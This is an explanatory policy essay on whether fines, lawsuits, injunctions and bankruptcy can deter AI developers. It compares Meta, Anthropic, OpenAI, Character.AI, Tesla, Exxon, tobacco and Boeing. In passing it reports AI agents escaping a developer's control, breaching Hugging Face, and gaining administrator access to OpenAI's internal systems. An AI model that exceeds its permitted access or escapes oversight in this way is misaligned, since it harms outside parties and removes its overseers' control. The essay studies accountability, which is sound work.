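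Shareholders could object to risks that cost them money, but they don't always have the votes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters but no right to profit. A company belonging to the seven founders holds that share. A trust chooses most of the board, and its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. That may make them more willing to turn down a profitable risk, but it also means they lose no money of their own if Anthropic has to pay a penalty.

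Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, owns roughly an eighth of the company, so a $25 billion penalty would cost him about $3 billion on paper. But he controls most of the votes, so the other shareholders could not vote him out.

Some of Meta's shareholders asked a Delaware court to order Zuckerberg and other current and former directors and executives to repay the company more than $8 billion in penalties and costs from the Cambridge Analytica affair. The parties settled for $190 million in 2025, on the second day of the trial.

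### What Meta and Anthropic did after paying

The largest part of that $8 billion was a $5 billion penalty from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2019. The FTC had accused Facebook, as Meta was then called, of breaking a 2012 privacy order. The penalty was a record for a privacy case and came to about 9 percent of Facebook's 2018 revenue, but the company's share price rose on the day news of the settlement broke.

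Facebook (now Meta) also had to accept an independent assessor and stricter privacy rules. Meta says it has since spent billions of dollars on its privacy programme. But in 2023 the FTC accused it of breaking the new order as well, and said the assessor had found gaps in the programme. Meta called the accusation a political stunt. If the FTC is right, the penalty and the order together did not make Meta obey.

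Meta's August 2026 settlement with the states cost more, but the payments are spread over ten years. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) reports that Meta must pay $12.19 billion, rising to $17.1 billion only if other platforms accept similar terms. The required payments average about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue, which PBS's *Meta reaches 17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* gives as $201 billion.

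The settlement is less than 1 percent of the $1.4 trillion that Meta estimated the four states leading the trial were seeking (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta faces potential $1.4 trillion in penalties*), though Meta had good reason to exaggerate the demand.

Meta's third-quarter results included a $9.89 billion charge for the settlement, which reduced operating profit by 43 percent from what it would otherwise have been. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) reports that the shares then rose as much as 7 percent, even though New Mexico's $25 billion penalty had become public the same day. Investors may have been relieved that the legal costs weren't worse, or pleased that revenue beat expectations. Meta also spent $34.91 billion that quarter on data centres and other capital projects, so the settlement did not stop its investment in AI.

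The settlement does require Meta to change its products. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block between midnight and 6 a.m. and an independent auditor. Only a parent could lift the limit or the block. Facebook and Instagram earn money by showing people advertisements, so these terms may matter more to Meta than paying $1.2 billion a year. They also raise the problem of competition again, because teenagers can switch to another app. Meta (2026) said the protections would be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopted them too.

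In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers because it had downloaded pirated copies of about 500,000 books. The payment supports the idea that penalties can deter rich companies, although Anthropic would take in that much in about a week at its November 2026 rate of sales. It agreed to destroy the pirated files but kept its models, and its business continued to grow.

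The settlement came to about $3,000 a book, and Anthropic could have bought most of the books for a small fraction of that. The payment was probably more than a hundred times the cost of obeying the law, even if it looks tiny beside the company's revenue, so a developer that expected to pay that much would have bought the books.

The threat of a lawsuit seems to have influenced Anthropic. According to the judge in the case, the company became less keen on pirated books for legal reasons, and in 2024, before the authors sued, it began buying printed books and scanning them. It still kept the pirated copies. The law allowed damages of up to $150,000 a book for deliberate infringement, or about $75 billion in total, so Anthropic paid about 2 percent of the most it could have owed.

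### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine can be worse than none. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where teachers had to wait with the children if parents came late. The researchers counted late parents for four weeks. Six centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3 at the time, for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing.

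Within a few weeks of the fine's introduction, about twice as many parents were coming late as before. After 12 weeks the six centres ended the fine, but parents kept arriving late just as often. There was no such change at the four centres without a fine.

Before the fine, parents may have felt that they were imposing on the teachers. Once they were being fined, they could see the extra care as a service they were paying for, and it was cheaper than a babysitter, who cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest another explanation, that parents hadn't known what would happen if they were often late, and the fine showed them that the worst consequence was mild.

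The second explanation is more worrying for AI law. A developer that doesn't know how New York will treat a hidden escape might fear a terrible penalty, but under the RAISE Act it knows the maximum fine. However, New York triples that maximum for later violations, while the day-care centres never raised their fine. The experiment also didn't test large fines, and most parents would surely have been on time if the centres had charged 500 shekels.

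Some campaigners have decided to stop asking for money. The Dutch group The Firewall explains in *Voor Meta zijn miljoenenboetes een vaste kostenpost* ("For Meta, fines of millions are a fixed cost") that it is seeking a ban instead.

### Do customers and investors punish companies too?

A company might lose much more than the penalty if scandal drives away its customers and investors. Researchers estimate this extra loss by measuring the fall in the company's market value when news of wrongdoing appears. They subtract the fines, damages and clean-up costs, and treat the rest as lost reputation.

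*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) examined the share prices of listed American companies that had broken environmental laws between 1980 and 2000. Prices fell only by about as much as the legal penalties would cost. Investors apparently didn't expect the companies to lose business over pollution.

Companies that lie to investors suffer much more than companies that pollute. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) found in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* that these companies' reputational losses were more than seven times all their legal penalties combined. Deceived investors will demand better terms or go elsewhere, but people downstream of a polluting factory may never have bought anything from it and so have no business to withdraw.

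Hugging Face resembles the person downstream, because it was an outsider harmed by the developer. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50 percent in the quarter of the breach, so customers didn't leave in large numbers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that sales then levelled off, but nothing links this to the breach. A developer that harms outsiders will probably lose little beyond what the law makes it pay, but one that lied to its own business customers about safety could lose much more.

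### Remedies that are harder to absorb

A fine based on turnover keeps pace with a developer's growth, but it has no particular connection with the harm done. The most OpenAI could be fined under the EU's 3 percent rule is about $1.2 billion, which would be far too much for a late document and far too little for a $10 billion disaster. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, which might cost the company more than the fine.

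A court can instead make a company give up the profits it made by breaking the law. This removes the reason for the violation without requiring the court to measure the harm. But a company with a good chance of escaping liability would still come out ahead on average, because at worst it gives back what it gained. Florida and California both want OpenAI's profits, but there may be none to collect. According to unverified figures from EconoTimes, OpenAI will spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026, and Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter. Both companies may still have gained users and a higher valuation by moving fast, and a court can't easily seize those gains.

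Taking back executives' pay puts the cost on the people who made the decisions. The board of Wells Fargo, an American bank, took back about $69 million from its former chief executive, John Stumpf, after staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. Federal rules require listed companies to recover some bonuses after correcting errors in their financial statements, but not after safety failures. An AI company could write a rule covering safety failures into its executives' contracts, and a state could demand one in a settlement.

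A court can also appoint a monitor. OpenAI could easily afford the salary, but the monitor would make it harder for the company to hide another escape. Meta's experience since 2019 suggests that somebody must also be ready to act on what the monitor finds.

The FTC has sometimes ordered companies to delete AI models. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete face recognition software that it had developed with customers' photos. The cost of such an order rises with the value of the model, and for a leading model it could exceed any fine in American law. But courts may be reluctant to order the deletion of a model that hundreds of millions of people use, far more than depended on Everalbum's software.

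### A slowdown ordered by a judge

An injunction doesn't have a price. If a developer disobeys one, a judge can raise the fines every day until it complies.

Wells Fargo's case shows that an order can matter much more than a fine. In 2016 the bank paid $185 million in penalties over fake accounts, a small sum for one of the largest banks in the world. In 2018 the Federal Reserve, which supervises American banks, barred it from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets until it had improved its management. The limit lasted until June 2025, and during those seven years Wells Fargo had to turn away business that its rivals could take.

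A judge could similarly forbid OpenAI to test models above a certain level of ability until an outside expert had approved its test environment. If this delayed a new model by six months and reduced OpenAI's revenue of about $50 billion a year by 10 percent during that time, the order would cost the company $2.5 billion. California's penalty would be $200,000 for each defendant if the judge counted one violation for each loss of control.

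Competition makes an injunction a stronger threat. A developer may accept a fine because releasing early keeps it ahead of its rivals, but an injunction takes away that lead by stopping the developer while its rivals carry on. A court-ordered slowdown could therefore be worse for a single developer than the coordinated slowdown Amodei wants, which would delay everyone. A developer that expected such an order would have a strong reason to repair its test environment first.

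The state would still have to win the order. American judges usually want proof that the danger continues and that money couldn't repair the harm. OpenAI can point to the safeguards it has strengthened since July. But the California Attorney General's complaint describes other attacks that came to light after the breach, including one on foreign government databases of health information and one in which agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

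An order like this would have many of the drawbacks that supporters of liability see in a slowdown. The judge would face the same questions as an official running an approval system. The official would probably have a permanent technical staff, while the judge would depend mainly on experts hired by the two sides.

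## Can a rich company outlast the lawsuits or change the law?

A developer can settle, delay the case for years or ask legislators to change the rules before a judge orders it to stop testing or a jury awards damages. *Why the “Haves” Come Out Ahead* (Galanter, 1974) explains why some litigants can do these things much better than others.

Galanter, a law professor, divided litigants into one-shotters, who rarely go to court, and repeat players, who fight many similar cases. A driver injured in a crash is a one-shotter, and the insurance company on the other side is a repeat player. The insurer has experienced lawyers and often wrote the contract in dispute. It can make up for a loss in later cases, while the driver may depend entirely on a single claim.

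A repeat player also cares more about precedent. Suppose 50 families bring similar lawsuits against a developer, and it expects ten of the cases to produce rulings that would hurt it later. It can offer those ten families generous settlements. They have good reason to accept, because they don't expect to sue again. The developer can then fight the weaker cases and appeal where it is most likely to win. Judges would develop the law on chatbots mostly from cases that the developer had chosen to fight.

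Galanter cites research on American car manufacturers whose dealers had sued them. A manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 of its lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because a favorable ruling would help it against every other dealer. Repeat players, meaning parties that are often in court, can also use what they learn there to lobby on the rules.

Galanter called these ideas speculative. Twenty-five years later, Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer wrote in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* that the essay was perhaps the most influential in its field. In federal appeals courts between 1925 and 1988, large organisations that regularly went to court won much more often than one-time litigants with fewer resources. They may have won partly because they had better cases.

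### How a developer can fight a claim

A developer can start by blaming the user. In November 2025 OpenAI's lawyers responded to the Raine family's suit by blaming any harm at least partly on the teenager's misuse of ChatGPT, which they called unauthorised and unforeseeable, Futurism reported. They argued that he had broken the terms of service by using ChatGPT while under age. They also cited a ban on asking for advice about self-harm and a clause against relying on ChatGPT as the only source of truth, according to Deseret News.

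The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI also said ChatGPT had directed Raine to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had disguised his intentions to get around its warnings. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

This defence may reduce the damages even if it doesn't defeat the claim, because California courts can take the victim's fault into account. But a company usually remains responsible for misuse it should have expected. OpenAI clearly expected some users to talk about suicide, since it had trained ChatGPT to direct them to help. California also lets minors cancel most contracts, and terms of use give OpenAI no defence against an outsider like Hugging Face that never accepted them.

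Futurism also reports that OpenAI asked the Raines for a list of people who attended their son's funeral, along with eulogies, photographs and videos from the service. Lawyers can sometimes justify such requests when a family claims damages for grief, but the requests still make suing more painful, and OpenAI's executives face nothing comparable.

Many consumer contracts, including OpenAI's terms for American users, send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a jury. An arbitrator's decision is usually confidential and sets no precedent. In September 2025 a Texas mother told a Senate hearing that Character.AI had pushed her into arbitration over harm to her son. She said the company had relied on terms he accepted at 15 and had tried to limit its liability to $100. Character.AI denied claiming that limit.

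Arbitration can backfire on a company when many people bring claims at once, because the company usually pays most of the arbitrators' fees. In 2020 a judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate separately with about 5,000 couriers, which meant paying roughly $9.5 million in fees before arbitrators decided any of the claims. State attorneys general can avoid arbitration because they never signed the contract.

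A claimant who gets into court needs the developer's test results and internal messages, and the developer may object that these contain trade secrets or private information. In The New York Times's copyright suit, OpenAI let the newspaper's experts examine training data only on a secure computer, and cited users' privacy when it resisted handing over 20 million chat logs. In January 2026, a judge upheld an order to produce the logs. Judges usually protect secrets by letting the other side's lawyers and experts see the material but not publish it. This lets the case continue, but another victim's lawyers may have to fight for the same documents.

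Some companies hold out longer in court. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* describes a family that asked a Florida judge to punish Tesla because, the family claimed, it had repeatedly refused to hand over records of tests on the underside of its cars. The sanctions would end the case in the family's favour, which would make hiding evidence far more expensive than a fine would.

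A company can also settle confidentially, as Character.AI did. Tesla did so in April 2024, just before a jury was due to hear a suit over the death of Walter Huang, whose car had crashed on Autopilot six years earlier. Secrecy makes it harder for other families to know what their claims are worth, but Galanter notes that lawyers can share information about settlements, so one payment can influence later ones.

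If the company loses at trial, it can appeal, which postpones payment and gives it another chance to reduce the award. A company facing prosecution can negotiate a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but drop it later if the company pays, cooperates and improves its practices. Companies in older industries have used both long appeals and these agreements effectively, though no AI developer is known to have needed such an agreement over a breach by its agents.

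### Exxon's nineteen years in court

In March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. In 1994 a jury ordered Exxon to pay $5 billion in punitive damages, about a year's profit for the company, to fishermen and others who had lost income. A federal appeals court sent the award back to the trial judge twice, then halved it in 2006. In June 2008 the US Supreme Court cut it to $507.5 million, about four days of Exxon's profit that year. By then thousands of the more than 32,000 claimants had died.

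Exxon paid for other parts of the damage much sooner. It spent about $2.1 billion on the clean-up and agreed in 1991 to pay the federal and Alaskan governments at least $900 million. The long appeal mainly reduced the punitive damages, the part of the award meant to deter other companies.

Exxon also tried to change the rules, as Galanter had predicted. It helped fund academic research on how unpredictably juries set punitive damages. The Supreme Court refused to rely on that research because of who had paid for it, but still limited punitive damages in maritime cases like this one to the amount of compensatory damages. Exxon had paid for the appeal, but the limit also benefited other shipping companies.

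Congress moved much faster than the courts. In August 1990, 17 months after the spill, it passed a law that phased in double hulls for oil tankers.

### Tobacco's four decades of victories

Smokers began suing cigarette companies in 1954 and brought roughly 800 claims over the next 40 years without collecting any damages. The companies argued that smokers had known the risks and chosen to smoke, much as OpenAI blames users for misuse. They also fought every case as expensively as they could. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds wrote in a memo that the company had won by making its opponents spend all their money.

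Federal preemption also helped the companies. In 1988 a jury awarded $400,000 to the husband of Rose Cipollone, a smoker who had died of lung cancer. An appeals court overturned the award, and in 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that a federal law on cigarette labels blocked some of the family's claims about inadequate warnings. The justices let other claims continue, but the family dropped the suit later that year, nine years after it was filed.

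The states were much harder to wear down. Mississippi sued in 1994 to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and almost every other state followed. The companies couldn't argue that a state had chosen to smoke. Leaks and court orders also revealed documents showing that executives had long known nicotine was addictive. In November 1998 the largest manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to restrict their advertising. The other four states had already settled for about $40 billion. Stan thinks lawyers are now using the same methods against AI companies.

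The manufacturers kept selling cigarettes for the 44 years between the first lawsuit and the settlement. They then passed much of the settlement's cost to smokers, raising prices by 45 cents a pack within days. An AI developer might find it harder to pass on the cost if its customers could switch to a rival that had nothing to pay.

### Boeing's agreements with prosecutors

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government by misleading officials about software that helped cause the crashes. In January 2021 they agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing paid about $2.5 billion and improved its compliance. Only $243.6 million of this was a criminal penalty, while airlines received $1.77 billion and victims' families received $500 million.

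In January 2024, two days before the three-year agreement was due to end, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal that December. In May 2025 the Justice Department, by then under President Trump, offered to drop the case in return for about $1.1 billion in fines, safety spending and further money for the families. The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he doubted that the new agreement would hold Boeing to account. The only person to stand trial, a former Boeing pilot, had been acquitted in 2022.

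Seven years after the first crash, Boeing had paid a large sum under its agreements with prosecutors but had not been convicted. US regulators had grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash and kept it grounded for 20 months. The grounding cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, several times as much as the two agreements with prosecutors combined.

### What delay is worth to an AI developer

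Delay saves money even for a company that loses in the end. Take the developer that could spend $200 million on testing and cut its expected damages by $400 million. Suppose it can earn 10 percent a year on money it keeps in the business, and would have to pay any damages ten years from now. The saving is then worth much less today:

$400 million ÷ 1.10¹⁰ ≈ $154 million

Testing now costs more than it saves, so the company releases the model early. Any delay longer than about seven years would have the same effect. If the company could earn 20 percent a year, as a fast-growing AI developer might hope to, four years would be enough.

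A court can cancel this advantage by adding interest to the damages at the rate the company earns on its money. New Mexico's 15 percent rate would make a long appeal expensive for Meta. But many American courts add no interest for the years before a verdict in an injury case. After the verdict, federal courts use a rate tied to the government's borrowing costs, which is usually far lower than an AI company's returns.

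AI also changes much faster than oil tankers or cigarettes. The verdict over a fatal Tesla crash in April 2019 came more than six years later. Six years before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had only just released GPT-3, which could write passable paragraphs but couldn't have broken into a company. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, less than six months after the Raines sued over it and long before any jury could decide whether it was defective. An order to fix GPT-4o would now achieve very little. A judge could still order OpenAI to test later models properly, but would first have to decide whether what went wrong with GPT-4o was relevant to them.

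A developer that expects to pay damages with full interest has a reason to be careful now, even if the case takes a decade. But it also needs to know what courts will consider careful, and slow cases leave that unsettled while it releases more models.

### Asking states for protection from liability

A developer can also try to change the law so that it never has to pay. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that in 2026 OpenAI supported SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would protect frontier developers from liability when their models contributed to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection would apply even if someone used a model to make a nuclear or biological weapon. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the company's support and said the bill would reduce serious risks while still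 letting people and businesses use the technology.

The developer would have to publish a safety plan and would lose its protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. According to PPC Land, the developer could skip the safety protocol for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference between that model and one it had already evaluated.

Under this bill, a careless developer could have to pay for $500 million of property damage but not for $10 billion. The company in the testing example would expect to pay nothing for the disaster, so it would have no financial reason to prevent it. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's model bill would make developers strictly liable once the harm passed similar thresholds.

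Anat Lior told Munis that SB 3444 set the bar very low, because it would be extremely hard to prove that a company had used AI to cause harm on purpose. Weil called the bill "pretty indefensible". Anthropic also opposed it, and supported a rival bill that would make developers liable for some harms to children. Experts expected SB 3444 to fail, and in July Illinois enacted a different law, SB 315, which requires leading developers to let independent auditors check whether they keep their safety commitments (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026).

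AI companies had more success in California. In 2024 legislators passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms. OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* calls the replacement bill watered-down and describes the liability provision as the most controversial part of the original.

In 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to rely less on enforcement before harm occurs and more on liability afterwards, which is close to what Sacks now wants. Amodei wrote in December 2026 that the other big companies had hated the bill, and that he had drafted alternative versions and phoned the governor himself, according to 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). Critics asked why the head of an AI company was helping to write the law.

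OpenAI has also asked for safe harbours, rules that treat a company as complying with the law if it takes certain steps. In August 2025, while California was debating SB 53, OpenAI's head of global affairs sent Newsom a letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). It proposed that developers following certain federal or international frameworks should count as complying with state law. This could save them from doing the same paperwork twice, but it would be a problem if the other framework were weaker than state law, or if following it also protected a developer from victims' lawsuits.

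### Asking Congress to override the states

Gun makers won protection from Congress in 2005. Dozens of cities had sued them, and the new law preempted most such suits, including some already in progress.

AI companies came close to something similar in 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation inside a budget bill. A Senate Commerce Committee analysis warned that the ban could block lawsuits over deaths caused by self-driving cars or mistaken diagnoses, because the Supreme Court has treated product liability as a form of regulation. The House text spared some laws that applied equally to other products, so ordinary claims might have survived. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

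Supporters of preemption say companies can't follow fifty different sets of rules. Weil thinks this is a weak argument against liability, because the basic rules of negligence vary little between states and strict liability doesn't require companies to follow any particular procedure. He accepts that there is a case for a single federal liability law, which would preserve the threat of lawsuits.

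A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would have preempted state rules on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call (2026). Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI considered it the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but concluded in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that its preemption was so broad that the bill would do more harm than good unless Congress changed it. The draft's sponsors introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act. By December 4 the political mood had changed enough that none of the three main proposals before Congress would have overridden stronger state laws.

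#### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would preempt some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model, but only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

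Anthropic's draft bill would not have stopped victims from claiming damages. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, as saying that the bill preserved state common law on liability. This fits Amodei's later insistence that regulation should not weaken tort law.

But it would have weakened the power to suspend a model, which is the remedy rich companies find hardest to absorb. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the draft aimed to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Even the federal court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, thought this would probably make restricting a dangerous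 model harder than it already was. If a court read the text that way, a state like California could still collect penalties from OpenAI but might be unable to halt a dangerous model.

Cimino promised to revise the wording on preemption to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. He defended the strict test for blocking a model as a protection against abuse, but accepted that it shouldn't be so strict that the government could never use the power. Mowshowitz answered that with AI the government needs to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

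In December Amodei accepted responsibility for the mistakes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he described the document as less than a formal bill and said he hadn't read it. He therefore probably didn't plan the weak points himself, but legislators who received the draft had good reason to think it was what Anthropic wanted. Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* records that in June the company publicly urged Congress not to override the states without a rigorous federal law on catastrophic risks, a position that is hard to reconcile with the episode.

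### Spending on elections

AI companies and their investors also spend money to influence who gets elected. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws, raised about $125 million in 2025, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. One of its early targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026, and Amodei has said the company wanted to counter Leading the Future.

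These are small sums compared with what liability might cost. Testing the model in the example and paying for the remaining risk would cost the developer $300 million. A law freeing it from liability would let it skip the testing and save the full amount. Spending $30 million on politics would therefore be profitable if it raised the chance of such a law by more than 10 percentage points. The law would also cover the developer's later models, which would add to the savings.

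The developer's rivals would benefit from the law too, so each may prefer to let the others pay to get it passed. But there are only a few frontier developers, so they can share the cost more easily.

### How people still beat rich companies

The litigation over a 2019 Tesla crash tested several of these tactics. George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car drove through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

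Tesla blamed McGee. It had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and ordered it to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The jurors evidently accepted that McGee had misused the car but still thought Tesla deserved punishment, which should worry OpenAI's lawyers in the Raine case.

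The trial also brought out important crash data that Tesla had said it couldn't find. An expert working for the victims recovered the data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent it to Tesla within minutes. Tesla said its failure to find the data was an honest mistake. People suing over a frontier model couldn't recover records of its training and testing this way, because the developer keeps them.

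In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence more than supported it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. Other repeat players, including insurers, tort reform campaigners and a technology trade group, backed it in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*. They want the appeals court to reject what they call an expansion of product liability law, and such a ruling would help many companies besides Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

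Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, supports Tesla too, even though he is suing OpenAI and considering criminal charges against it. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that he and the attorneys general of Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times the compensation. They argue that excessive awards discourage useful innovation.

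About three weeks earlier, Uthmeier's fundraising committee had accepted $25,000 from a political committee linked to a firm that lobbies for Tesla, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The firm has many clients, and nobody has shown that the money came from Tesla. A Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of driver assistance systems stalled in March, though its sponsor can introduce it again.

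A family like the Raines can sue a company of any size because some lawyers take a share of the award instead of charging by the hour. Galanter pointed out that such a lawyer can spend only a limited amount of time on one case. But a lawyer who handles twenty similar cases can use the same experts and documents in all of them, and becomes a repeat player too. Combining the ChatGPT cases in San Francisco has this effect. Bernard and Hendrix note that Tech Justice Law had helped bring a dozen suits against OpenAI in California before it filed more in October.

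The eight states suing OpenAI have separate cases but share lawyers. If OpenAI settles with Arizona to avoid a bad ruling, the same lawyers can still seek that ruling in Iowa. But one law firm's view of what makes a good settlement could influence all eight states, and a single large payment might end most of the cases before trial.

Judges can also refuse to let a defendant delay a trial. In another fatal crash case, a Florida judge declined to pause proceedings only weeks before trial while Tesla appealed over which county should hear the case (Law360's *Fla. Court Won't Halt Fatal Crash Suit During Tesla Venue Bid*).

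The authors who sued Anthropic over pirated books reached a settlement in about 13 months. Evidence in the case showed that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, although only about 500,000 books qualified for payment. In July 2025 the judge let the authors sue as a class, with a trial due that December. Anthropic then had little to gain by waiting, because it faced possible damages of tens of billions of dollars within months.

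## What if the harm is greater than any company could pay for?

Anthropic had enough money to pay the writers whose books it had pirated. But a developer whose model blacked out a whole country for a month might owe far more than all its assets were worth. It would have no financial reason to prevent damage beyond what it could pay for.

### A developer with only $4 billion

In the earlier example, a new model has a 5 percent chance of doing $10 billion of harm, and six months of testing would cut that chance to 1 percent at a cost of $200 million. Suppose the developer could raise at most $4 billion before going bankrupt. Even if it is certain to lose in court, a disaster would cost it only $4 billion, and the victims would bear the other $6 billion. Its expected damages are $200 million if it releases the model now and $40 million if it tests first. Testing would therefore save it $160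 million in expected damages but cost $200 million, so it releases the model at once.

Larger damages can deter a developer that hopes to escape liability, but not one that already expects to lose everything it has, because a court can't take more than that.

Steven Shavell showed in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, that people who can't pay for all the harm they might do take too little care and do too much of the dangerous activity. A negligence rule works slightly better than strict liability in such cases. Under strict liability, the developer in the example tests only if it could pay more than $5 billion. Under negligence, a developer that has tested owes nothing, so testing saves it all of its expected damages. It therefore tests if it could pay more than $4 billion.

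A rich company can also make itself judgment-proof on purpose by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary that owns very little. American courts usually treat the two as separate companies unless the parent has abused the arrangement.

OpenAI, which is reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, could probably pay $10 billion in damages. Harm would start to exceed what a company of that size could pay at hundreds of billions of dollars, which is the scale of damage that Amodei warned could come within a year. Victims couldn't collect anything close to the full valuation, because it reflects the profits investors expect, and they would expect much less from a company whose model had just caused a disaster.

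### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI went bankrupt without causing harm on that scale. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. When it filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, it had between $50 million and $100 million in assets, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), and more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

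Character.AI told the court that it could no longer support the business because of its high costs and possible liabilities from lawsuits and dealings with regulators. The running costs were probably the larger problem. *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites the chief executive's declaration that the company spent $56.1 million on computing between January and August and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

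Bankruptcy automatically pauses most lawsuits against a company. People with injury claims are usually unsecured creditors, who get paid after lenders who hold collateral and the lawyers and advisers who run the bankruptcy. If $20 million were left for these creditors and they were owed $100 million, each would receive 20 cents on the dollar.

There may not be much money left in Character.ai's bankruptcy. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a buyer called Smirks and Pangs bid just over $32 million for its app, brand and AI models, and that Disney will pay $20 million for a licence and some other assets. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash. A judge was due to consider both sales on December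 7 and 8. If the company kept losing money at its August rate, it would use up more than $20 million between filing for bankruptcy and completing the sales, which was planned for the end of December.

Claimants can't expect to pursue the new owner either. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says that Character.AI wants to sell its assets free of all claims. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract Smirks and Pangs signed in November, before the auction raised the price, was conditional on a court finding that the buyer wasn't liable for users' earlier conversations. The chatbots could therefore stay online while the people they allegedly hurt share whatever remains of the sale price.

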